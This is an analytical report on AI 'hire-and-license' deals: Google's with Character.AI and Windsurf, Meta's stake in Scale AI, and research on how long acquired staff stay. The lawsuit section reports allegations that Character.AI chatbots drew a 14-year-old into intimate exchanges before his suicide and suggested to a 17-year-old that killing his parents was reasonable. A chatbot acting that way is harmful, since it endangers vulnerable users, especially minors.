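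Gemini 3.5 Pro still wasn't out. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent that day, and several former employees were pessimistic. One of them, Rohan Anil, wrote that it was "so over" for Google, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Google did not attribute the leadership change to the delays, and a spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected. Several employees had also publicly resigned for another reason, an April agreement that let the US military use Google's AI.

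Gemini did better than the pessimists expected, at least in the short run. Google began releasing Gemini 4 models in October. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though only selected users had access to it. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and the same firm ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google reached the top of the index four months after Shazeer left, with a different person in charge, but some of his work may well be in Gemini 4. He had been leading pre-training for a new generation of models, and a model of this size takes many months to build. Hassabis was already praising Gemini 4 to his staff on August 5, seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement. The models that Google begins in 2027 will be a better test of how much it lost when he left.

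### Can one researcher be worth $2.7 billion?

If all 30 or so hires had stayed until early December 2026, Google would have received about 70 person-years of work for $2.7 billion, or $39 million per person-year. By this crude measure, also used for the other deals, Google paid roughly ten times as much as the buyers of Adept's or Inflection's teams. The actual figure is higher because at least one of the hires, Shazeer, has left. If Google was paying for him alone, it spent about $4 million for each day he stayed.

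Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that Shazeer was "clearly a great person in that space" but wondered whether he was 20 times as good as other people. For the same money, Google could have paid 100 researchers each $13.5 million a year for two years.

The case for the price is that a good idea about model design applies to everything a company trains and runs. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing for its models. If a researcher's ideas make that computing 2.7 percent more productive, the company saves $1.35 billion a year, or $2.7 billion over two years. That is a small gain in this field. Microsoft said its second base model used computation at least six times as efficiently as its first.

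Shazeer has had ideas of that kind before. Besides his work on the Transformer, he did early work on mixture-of-experts models, the design that Amazon's Ergo and Microsoft's MAI models use, and on faster text generation. A person with that record may be worth more than 100 very good engineers who would mostly carry out existing plans.

Google would have made progress without Shazeer, so the deal should be judged only on what he added. Dean, Vinyals and thousands of others were already working on the same problems. Ideas also spread through publications and job changes, so a company's advantage may last only a few months. Shazeer knows a great deal about how Google builds its models, including which approaches failed. Even if he took no documents, that knowledge could save OpenAI a lot of expensive experiments.

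Google plausibly got its money's worth, because a small improvement across its huge budget would have been enough to justify the price. Nobody outside the company can show that it did. The price is also a poor guide to how much Google valued Shazeer's work. Investors had valued his company at $1 billion, and they had to agree before he could leave on good terms. Google paid the shareholders, including Shazeer, for their consent. OpenAI hired him two years later without having to buy out any investors.

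The deal kept the founder from rivals for 22 months, which may have been valuable because Gemini caught up during that time. But he now works for the competitor that most worried Google in 2024.

### Character.AI after the deal

Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel and a former Snap executive, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Most of the staff stayed, but the company had lost the people who designed its models, and it stopped training large models from scratch. It planned instead to further train open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. It then focused on its consumer chatbots.

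This was sensible because open-weight models were improving quickly, and a company that sells conversations with fictional characters doesn't need the best model. Its spending on computing fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but even the lower computing bill was larger than its revenue in its best month. In the deal, the company had also lost Shazeer, an expert on reducing the cost of generating text, which was then its largest expense.

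Karandeep Anand became chief executive in 2025, when the company had about 70 employees, and promised to improve its entertainment and safety. About a year after the founders left, the company was discussing a sale with potential buyers. It was also seeking a few hundred million dollars of new investment at a valuation of over $1 billion, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. Neither plan rescued the company, which by then was facing lawsuits likely to worry buyers.

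### The lawsuits, and why they named Google

In October 2024, less than three months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after long and intimate exchanges with chatbots on the platform. Other families later sued as well. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to Fortune (2026).

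Setzer died in February 2024, about five months before Google made its deal, so Garcia couldn't argue that the license or the hiring had caused his death. Her case against Google relied mostly on earlier ties. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology while at Google, that Google staff had warned of its dangers, and that Google had later supplied Character.AI with computing power. She cited the $2.7 billion deal as further evidence of how close the two companies were.

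Her lawyers used these allegations to argue that Google was liable on two main grounds. The first was that Google had supplied a component of the app, the language model. Under product liability law, a company that supplies a part can be responsible for harm if the part is defective, or if the company took a substantial role in building it into the finished product. The second was aiding and abetting, which requires that Google knew Character.AI was doing something wrongful and gave it substantial help.

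Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed both theories to go forward. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are correct and decides only whether they could support a claim.

In January 2026, before any jury had ruled on the claims, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, and did not disclose the terms. So there is no final ruling on whether a buyer in Google's position is liable for a startup's product.

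One of the main attractions of a hire-and-license deal is that old liabilities stay with the startup, but the suits still show that this protection is limited. Google had not bought Character.AI, but it had hired the two founders whom Garcia was suing and had far more money than the startup, so plaintiffs had a strong reason to try to connect it to the product. This risk was unusually high because the technology had begun at Google. Amazon had no comparable history with Adept or Covariant. Buying the whole company would probably have been worse for Google, which would then have owned the app and inherited every claim against it.

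While the lawsuits were going on, Character.AI added messages that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though they could still create stories and videos. The restriction addressed the main complaint in the suits, but it also removed teenagers' main reason to use the app.

### Bankruptcy

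Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a buyer. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had quit because they doubted it would survive. Anand had left the month before to become Disney's chief technology officer, and Colin Adams was now in charge.

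Character.AI announced the winning bids on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology. Together the bids come to about 2 percent of the valuation implied by Google's deal.

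| Date | Event | Value of Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Funding round | $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Google's deal | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | Talks with investors | More than $1 billion |
| December 2026 | Winning bids in bankruptcy | About $52 million |

Disney's bid is a rare indication of what the license was worth in these deals. Google paid 135 times as much for a non-exclusive license that came with Shazeer and his researchers. The comparison isn't exact, since the technology was two years older by the time Disney bid and a bankrupt company can't bargain hard, but the gap is so large that most of Google's money must have been for the people. Disney in effect carried out a small hire-and-license deal with what Google had left behind. Besides Anand, it had already hired other Character.AI employees, and it agreed to have them help keep the platform running during the bankruptcy.

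Google does not deserve all the blame for the collapse. Adams told the court that the company had always struggled to make a profit, and the suits concerned a product that the company's founders had designed and released. But the deal paid the investors and Shazeer handsomely and left the staff with a business that had never covered its costs. Whatever shares the employees received in 2024 are probably worthless now, because a bankrupt company must pay its creditors before its shareholders.

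The sale would transfer users' chat histories, which often contain very private information. Character.AI has about 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale, arguing that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. The company says that adults will be able to keep using their accounts and that it will not transfer any accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The outcome for users depends on the court, which scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026.

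## Two larger deals of 2025: Google and Windsurf, Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A month later Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and hired its founders. Google's deal had the same structure as the 2024 deals, but Meta bought shares instead of a license.

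Both of the main hires still had leading roles in November 2026, about 18 months after the deals, but it is too early to call that good retention. At the same point after the earlier deals, David Luan was still running Amazon's AGI Lab and Noam Shazeer was still helping to lead Gemini. Luan left after 20 months and Shazeer after 22. For now, the products and what happened to the two startups are better evidence of how the 2025 deals turned out.

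### How Google got Windsurf's founders

Windsurf made an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for writing and testing code, with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI reportedly offered $3 billion for the whole company in April 2025. The sale failed because of concern that Microsoft might get access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Cognition acquires Windsurf after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google* (2025). Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and sold its own coding assistant.

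Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period expired, and on July 11 Google announced its deal. Cai, Hu and Lamba, in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, reported that the license was non-exclusive and that Google took no stake in the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research and development staff joined Google DeepMind. Roughly 40 staff went with the founders, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*. Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed.

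Google therefore paid four fifths of what OpenAI had offered for the entire company and got about a sixth of the staff. Part of the price presumably reflected competition for those employees. The deal also kept talent from a rival more clearly than the 2024 deals did, since OpenAI had been close to getting the whole team.

Business Today (2025) described the $2.4 billion as a "licensing and compensation deal", which suggests that, unlike the fees of 2024, it included pay for the people Google hired. It is unclear how much of the total was pay. The whole sum comes to about $43 million per person-year since the deal, assuming 40 hires and no departures. The figure for Character.AI at the same length of time after its deal would have been about $64 million. That excludes the hires' new pay, so the real gap between the two deals is probably wider.

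It is also unclear how much of the new pay depends on staying at Google. If even a quarter of the $2.4 billion went to about 40 people, they would get $15 million each on average. Many of them could retire on that if Google paid it at the start.

### What happened to the other 200

If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, the deal would have paid employees who held shares, but Google's deal left most of them with shares in a company that had just lost its founders. Investors were to receive cash from the license fee and keep their shares, according to Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind*. Thurrott's *Windsurf is Acquired by Cognition* says the employees who stayed felt slighted. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive.

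Cognition, the startup that makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy Windsurf on Monday, July 14, three days after Google's announcement. The deal covered the product, the trademark, the intellectual property and the remaining team, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), Windsurf's law firm. "Last week, we lost our founders and our research team," Wang wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted.

Cognition did not disclose the price, but it promised that every employee would benefit. It sped up the vesting of their shares and waived the "cliff", an initial period, often a year, during which none of an employee's shares vest. The waiver helped the newest staff most, because they would otherwise have had no vested shares to sell.

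Wang had much more to offer a buyer than the people running Adept or Character.AI did. Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue, at least 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users, according to The American Bazaar. Its revenue from businesses was doubling every quarter. Google's license was non-exclusive, so Windsurf still owned its technology and could sell it. Wang also joked that Windsurf was "friends with Anthropic again". Anthropic had sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its models the month before, presumably because OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

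Windsurf's remaining staff did better than those left behind in most of the 2024 deals because Cognition bought the company. If no second buyer had turned up, they would have been in much the same position as the 20 employees left at Adept, though with a better product to sell.

### What the Windsurf team built at Google

The team's mandate was narrow and matched its experience. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, wanted it to improve Gemini's coding agents and use of software tools. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman had instead taken over a division with many existing products.

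Google released the team's product, Antigravity, alongside Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, four months after the deal. Adept's team took more than twice as long to produce a preview of Nova Act. According to Google (2025), a developer gives an Antigravity agent a task, and the agent plans the work, writes the code and checks the result, using the code editor, the command line and a web browser. A separate screen lets the developer supervise several agents at once.

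Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, at first took the product for another copy of Cursor, a popular AI code editor, but found some interesting new ideas on a closer look. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, called it "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". That similarity reflects fairly well on the deal, because Google wanted Windsurf's product skills quickly and got them, and the license would have let the team reuse what it had already built. The link between the hired people and the product is also unusually clear. Mohan leads Antigravity, and Kevin Hou, its head of product engineering at launch, also came from Windsurf.

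The second version, released in May 2026, went badly, at least at first. Antigravity 2.0 replaced the code editor with a conversational screen for directing agents, and Google kept the old editor as a separate application. When Gergely accepted an update to the original program, it turned into the new one, leaving him with two applications and no editor. Other developers complained of bugs and said that Antigravity could use up the daily allowance of a $100-a-month subscription within minutes. Google's launch video showed a folder named after Codex, OpenAI's competing product, which suggested that some of Antigravity's developers were using Codex.

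Gergely was writing the day after the launch, and Google may have fixed many of these faults since. But he also thought Google drives developers away by replacing its tools every six to twelve months, a problem the Windsurf team can't solve alone. Without figures for regular users, it is hard to say whether Antigravity has succeeded.

Google's next move suggests that its $2.4 billion deal had not given it everything it needed to catch up in coding. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for another hire-and-license deal, with a startup called Mechanize. Mechanize builds the exercises on which coding agents train. Each consists of an instruction, a working codebase and a program that grades the agent's attempt. Building these is different work from designing an editor, so the talks don't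 show that Google was unhappy with Mohan's team. It is unclear whether the two companies reached an agreement.

In an April 2026 podcast episode from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins (2026), Mohan called anything built around a model "a massively depreciating asset", because the next model may be able to do the same job unaided. If he is right, the technology Google licensed in 2025 is already worth much less, and the deal's value depends on the people it hired.

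Mohan was still at Google on November 30, 2026, when Schneider (2026) introduced him as the lead of Antigravity in *How agents are reshaping software engineering*. Hou discussed his work on the product in April. Chen's current position is unclear, as is how many other Windsurf hires remain.

### Why Meta bought half of Scale AI

Scale AI supplied the labeled data that companies use to train models. It had people sort, correct or write examples, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. It was a much larger business than any of the startups in the 2024 deals, with $870 million in revenue that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta to pay ~$15B for 49% stake in Scale AI* (2025).

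Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in a deal that valued the company at more than $29 billion. It was Meta's second-largest deal, after its $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, according to TheWrap's *Meta Invests $14.3 Billion in Scale AI*. The shares have no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale remained a separate company under Jason Droege, previously its chief strategy officer. Wang and a small group of colleagues went to Meta.

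Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risk of a full purchase, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as *Meta Befriends Scale AI* notes.

That explains why Meta didn't buy the whole company, but not why it bought a stake rather than a license. Meta never gave its reasons, but some are likely. Much of Scale's value lay in its workforce and contracts, which a software license would not have covered. A stake can also rise in value or be sold, but Meta couldn't have recovered a license fee. And a company generally owes no tax on money it receives for new shares, while a license fee counts as income. On a payment of this size, selling shares could have saved billions of dollars in tax.

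Scale distributed Meta's money to its investors and employees in proportion to their holdings and kept about $900 million in cash, according to TBPN Digest. So employees who owned shares received money even if they stayed at Scale, whereas those who stayed at their companies in the 2024 deals often received none.

### How Wang came to run Meta's AI work

Wang was an unusual choice because he had run a data company rather than a research lab. In April 2025, just after Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began asking people for advice. He messaged Wang, and they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Both men recalled the exchange on a podcast described in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

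The memo's first two principles were that a lab needs a small number of very good people and a willingness to start again from nothing. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction of Llama and wanted someone who could persuade leading researchers to leave other labs. Two months later he put Wang in charge of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Wang's mandate was broader than that of anyone hired in the 2024 deals except perhaps Suleyman, and he had no contract like Microsoft's with OpenAI restricting him. He also had a huge budget. Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, so the Scale deal cost about a tenth of one year's investment. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, warned Wang at the end of 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

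### The Muse models

Wang's lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after the deal. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reported that it was Meta's first new model in a year and its first without open weights. *Life After Llama* reported that it led some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but was weaker at coding and agent work. Meta presented the model as proof that its new design worked and could be used to build larger models.

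The updates came quickly. The table gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The August figures are from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the September figures from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October figures from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

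| Model (2026) | Score at the time | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | 52 | Fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 54 | Seven points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 62 | Third, behind two Claude models |
| Muse Wonder Full (October) | 56 | Level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 |

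The scores can't be compared across dates. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 in the August comparison, where version 1.2 scored 54. On the August scale, Meta had gained 11 points in four months, a large improvement given that the best model scored 61.

Meta's best results came from versions that few people could use at first. The top version of Muse Spark 1.3 was in a limited preview for Meta's partners, and Wonder Full required a subscription to Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Meta was also near the top of the index only briefly. By November 18, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the first three places.

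Meta's high-end models are also expensive. Muse Wonder, the less capable of the two October models, cost $6.95 per task on the index in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released that month, scored eight points lower and cost 14 cents per task, a third of what Anthropic's equally strong Claude Haiku 5.5 cost.

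The models also power the Muse app, a personal agent that Meta launched in the US on September 8. It had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks and became the most popular free app in Apple's store. Suleyman's Copilot never had a comparable start, although Meta could promote Muse to the many users of its other apps.

This is a stronger record after 18 months than any of the 2024 teams had, both in product and in contribution to the buyer's main model. It reflects Wang's performance as a leader and recruiter, but it is little evidence of how Scale's staff performed, since only a small group came with him. The lab was still hiring in August 2026, when it recruited Luke Metz, according to Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines Lab and had returned to OpenAI earlier that year. People who move so often may not stay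 at Meta either, and it is unclear how many researchers have already left Wang's lab. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer on November 23, 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

### What the deal cost Scale

Scale's business depended on working for competing AI companies. A data supplier learns about its customers' plans from the examples they order, which show the skills they want their next models to have. After the deal, Meta, one of these customers' main rivals, owned almost half of Scale. Meta's lack of voting rights did little to reassure them, especially since Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while running Meta's AI work. Google and Microsoft were already moving work away from Scale in June 2025, according to *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

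The startups in the 2024 deals lost their leaders and researchers, but their customers had much less reason to leave than Scale's did. Scale kept most of its staff, but customers were leaving because it was no longer neutral, and employees who had received a payout still had jobs that depended on those customers. It is unclear how much revenue Scale has lost since then or whether Meta's orders have made up for it.

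Meta owns part of Scale and bears part of that loss, so it is hard to say how much it paid to hire Wang. If the stake is still worth $14.3 billion, Meta got him and his colleagues for little more than their pay. If Scale has lost half its value, Meta effectively paid about $7 billion for them, more than twice what Google paid to bring back Shazeer.

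## What studies of acquired employees found

David Luan left Amazon after 20 months and Noam Shazeer left Google after 22. Whether those stays were short depends on how long people in their position usually stay, and four well-known deals are too few to show that. Researchers have measured a base rate, the share of hires who leave within a given time, for startups that larger companies bought outright, but apparently not yet for hire-and-license deals, so the older figures need some adjustment.

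### The census figures

The most useful numbers come from J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2019), which used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers every quarter. Kim followed about 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups, all less than ten years old, acquired between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with 1.6 million other new employees whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year, and matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

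Kim left out founders and others who had been at the startup from its first quarter, because they might have had a say in the sale. They were 13 percent of the acquired workers, and including them doesn't change the results. He also left out the roughly 10 percent of acquired workers who spent less than two quarters at the buyer.

The table shows the share of each group that had left before the start of a given calendar year. Each figure for acquired workers is the rate for ordinary hires plus Kim's estimated gap.

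| Left before the start of | Ordinary hires | Acquired workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first calendar year after the deal | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7 points |
| The second | 35.0% | 48.6% | 13.6 points |
| The third | 51.7% | 60.7% | 9.0 points |

The rows count departures by the end of each calendar year, so they only approximate one-, two- and three-year rates. If a deal closed in the middle of 2005, the second row covers people who left by the end of 2006, 18 months later, and the third covers those who left by the end of 2007, 30 months later. The two-year rate falls between these rows, at roughly 55 percent for acquired workers and 43 percent for ordinary hires.

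Kim writes that acquired workers are almost twice as likely as ordinary hires to leave, but almost all of the gap arises early. They are three times as likely to leave before the first new year. Among those who remain, about 24 percent leave in each of the next two years, compared with 26 or 27 percent of ordinary hires. Acquired workers who dislike their new employer seem to find out quickly.

The startups in the sample were not much like Adept or Inflection. Only 6 percent were software publishers, while 20 percent sold computer services and 11 percent were in architecture, engineering and related services. The acquired workers earned $77,000 a year on average. The records don't show job titles, employment contracts, or whether someone quit or lost their job. But Kim found no major difference between acquired workers who left and other leavers in how likely they were to become unemployed,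 which is some evidence that mass firings don't explain the gap.

### The argument about choice

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. An ordinary hire compares jobs and accepts one, but when a startup is for sale, the founders and a few investors decide, and most employees learn who the buyer is when the deal is done. Some had joined a startup because they didn't want to work for a large company. One employee whose startup became part of a large technology company told Kim that big companies prioritize "minimizing mistakes", while at small ones "we swing for the fences".

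To test this, Kim looked at people who had left each startup before its acquisition and calculated the share who joined another young firm. If most had, many of the remaining staff probably liked startups too. Acquired workers from the quarter of startups with the highest shares were about 12 percentage points more likely to have left the acquirer by the third year than those from the lowest quarter.

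A later draft, *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), compares acquired employees with ordinary hires who also moved from an entrepreneurial company to a more bureaucratic one. The mismatch made almost no difference to how long the ordinary hires stayed, presumably because they knew what they were getting into. This is good evidence that an unwanted employer drives people away, though it doesn't prove that asking them first would have kept them.

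Toby Stuart, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who has also studied acquired employees, accepts the mismatch as one cause of departures and adds another. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, he points out that these employees usually own shares in the startup, so the sale may give them enough money to leave. Kim doubts that this explains most departures in his data, because founders, whom he excluded, receive most of the gains. Stuart's explanation seems much stronger for founders.

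Buyers can improve with practice. In Kim's 2020 draft, each earlier startup acquisition was associated with a reduction of about 0.9 percentage points in departures. Experienced buyers were better at keeping the people they acquired, but no better at avoiding startups that would fit badly. This should help a company like Google, which has bought dozens of startups. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, finds a smaller gap in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stay, when employees had been at the startup for longer, and when the buyer keeps the startup as a separate unit. A founder's exit may therefore lead others to leave. But it may also be an early sign that the team is unhappy, so the finding doesn't show that keeping the founder would keep the team.

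### Who leaves, and where they go

Buyers tend to lose the employees they most need to keep. High earners normally change jobs less often than their colleagues, but Kim found that being acquired increased their departures more than it increased other people's. This additional increase appeared only from the second year. He suggests that high earners wait for the first large part of their shares to vest, although he could not see their contracts.

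Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result with different data. They searched more than 30 million résumés for people involved in all acquisitions of venture-backed startups over two decades, then paired each acquired employee with a "twin" whom the same buyer had hired directly that year. Résumés show job titles and degrees, which the census records lack. The acquired employees left at a much higher rate than their twins, and the difference was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees. Departures were highest in important executive, technical, business development and sales roles.

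This sample is closer to the AI deals than Kim's is, because venture capital funds backed all its startups and AI research teams consist largely of technical people with advanced degrees. But résumés include only what people choose to put on them, and like Kim's records, they can't reliably separate resignations from dismissals.

*Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, an earlier version of Kim's work, found that acquired workers who left were more likely to found companies. Many of these companies appeared to threaten the buyer's business and hurt its long-run performance, a problem for any buyer that hoped to keep talent from rivals. Most people known to have left the buyers in the AI deals have instead joined established competitors, probably because training a frontier model is so expensive that few people can do it at a new company.

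Yahoo bought the internet-calling startup Dialpad in 2005. Nearly all of Dialpad's 40 employees joined Yahoo to build its own calling service, with incentives to stay. More than 70 percent had left within three years, mostly out of frustration with procedures that slowed them down, and Yahoo eventually closed the business.

### How long founders stay

Founders do choose the deal, so Kim's argument about choice doesn't apply to them. *Post-acquisition retention of target founder-CEOs* (Aghasi, Colombo and Rossi-Lamastra, 2022) covers 448 acquisitions in which a company with more than 1,000 employees bought a high-tech firm with 500 or fewer. According to a summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, 63 percent of the acquired firms' chief executives stayed up to the second year after the purchase.

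Founders made up 44 percent of these chief executives. They were more likely to stay than hired executives only when the buyer wanted technology and the acquired firm was young. The AI deals meet both conditions. Adept and Inflection were each about two years old, while the average firm in the study was 13.

This suggests that the founders of AI startups would stay fairly long, but the reasoning behind it fits these deals less well. Aghasi and colleagues argue that buyers keep founders because they know how the acquired firm works, who its best people are and how to hold it together during integration. In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer hires a team without acquiring the firm, so it needs that help for a shorter time. It wants someone like Shazeer for his research, which he could do just as well for another employer.

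*Big Technology Acquisitions & Acqui-hire* (Akinci, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Liège, examines purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Akinci collected data on more than 300 startups from sources such as Crunchbase and LinkedIn, then estimated which founders stayed and for how long. Founders tended to leave sooner when a startup was older or had more founders, and founders of US startups tended to stay longer. The data have many gaps, so these patterns are suggestive at best. Startups with more founders may lose them sooner because a large company has only one or two jobs that feel like running a startup. That pattern would fit Adept, where four of the five founders who moved to Amazon had left within 20 months.

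### What happens to inventors' output

Retention doesn't measure how well people work after a deal. Studies of inventors can measure this a little better, because patents record who invented what. *Predictable Exodus* cites two such studies, by Kapoor and Lim (2007) and Seru (2014), in which acquisitions reduced the acquired firm's innovation. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) suggests this happens because inventors usually work in teams, and rearranging the teams after a deal takes time and makes each person less productive. The paper argues that less experienced inventors are the most likely to leave and that those who stay lose more of their productivity.

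That seems to contradict the findings of Kim and of Ng and Stuart that senior people are more likely to leave. The difference may depend on who decides whether an employee stays. A drug company can compare inventors' patents and keep those with the best records, while young inventors have few patents to show. In software, the best people get the most job offers and often decide for themselves whether to stay.

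Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, cited in *Predictable Exodus*, found that only 22 percent of inventors at acquired pharmaceutical firms stayed. Drug companies sometimes buy a rival to stop its product, and then they don't need its inventors. The figure is a poor guide to the AI deals, in which the buyer mainly wanted the people.

The finding about teams is more relevant. *Predictable Exodus* explains why companies buy whole teams using work by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, who found that inventors were less productive for years after a collaborator died early. If the same is true of AI research, losing a close collaborator also reduces the value of those who remain, and a count of person-years does not include this loss.

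### Research on the AI deals themselves

Research on hire-and-license deals from 2025 and 2026 has not produced retention figures of this kind. Much of it is legal, including *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Fridman and Haekens, 2026). A December 2025 review by economists at Analysis Group discusses why such deals may do less harm to competition than critics fear, citing workers' freedom to change jobs and the difficulty of absorbing a team.

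Hutchinson (2026) points out in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that the gains in a hire-and-license deal often go mainly to the people who move. Unvested shares help to keep these people, whereas upfront cash gives them the freedom to leave that Stuart describes.

S&P Global's *It's Not What You Acquire, It's Who You Acquire* (2025), which tracks the startups' headcounts, is the closest thing to a data set. Inflection's headcount fell from about 75 to just over 20 in the months after Microsoft's deal, then grew back to nearly 60 by mid-2025. Character.AI's fell from 191 in August 2024 to about 135 that December and settled at roughly 150.

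The drop at Character.AI is almost twice the number of people who went to Google, so others may have left because of the deal. But other reports put its staff at only about 130 when Google made the deal, and S&P Global dates the deal two months too late. These figures count people who left the startups, so they can't show how many stayed at Google or Microsoft.

### What to expect after two years

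A hire-and-license deal should have a lower exit rate than Kim's 55 percent, because the buyer picks the people it wants and each of them accepts an offer. *Predictable Exodus* cites Chatterji and Patro (2014), who collected about 100 acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013. The buyers usually dropped the startup's product, but roughly 90 percent of the engineers stayed for at least a year. That figure covers only the first year, however, and Kim's high earners began leaving in larger numbers in the second.

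The difference from an ordinary acquisition is also smaller than it looks. Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, so the buyer had wanted them and they had agreed to try working there. An engineer at Adept in June 2024 could choose between Amazon and a startup that was losing its founders, but had less freedom to compare employers than an ordinary applicant.

However, Kim expected people with better outside offers to leave more readily, and his results for high earners support this. Few workers have ever had offers as good as those available to leading AI researchers in 2025 and 2026. Many of these researchers also work in California, where changing jobs is easy. Kim found that the gap in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires was about the same whether or not a state strictly enforced non-compete agreements, but overall departures may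 still be higher where people are free to join a rival.

If choosing to join the new employer eliminated the extra turnover seen among acquired employees, about 43 percent of the hires would leave within two years, the rate for Kim's ordinary hires. If choice made no difference, 55 percent would leave. Outside offers could raise either figure. A reasonable estimate is that about half the team will leave within two years, with a plausible range of 40 to 60 percent.

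Departures at this rate are expensive. Suppose a buyer pays a $300 million license fee and hires 60 people in the middle of a year. If they left at the rate of Kim's acquired workers, the buyer would get about 88 person-years of work in the first two and a half years, and the fee would come to $3.4 million per person-year, not counting pay. It would get about 109 person-years, at $2.8 million each, if they left at the rate of ordinary hires, and 150, at $2 million each, if nobody left.

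By this standard, the Adept team as a whole may have stayed unusually long, since perhaps only a third had left after 25 months. Its founders, however, left much faster than one would expect from the 37 percent rate for chief executives.

The departures of Luan and Shazeer are less surprising than they seemed. If each of the four best-known hires of 2024 (Luan, Shazeer, Suleyman and Abbeel) had an independent 37 percent chance of leaving within two years, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least two would leave. If each had a 50 percent chance of leaving, that figure would rise to 69 percent.

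## How competition authorities treated the deals

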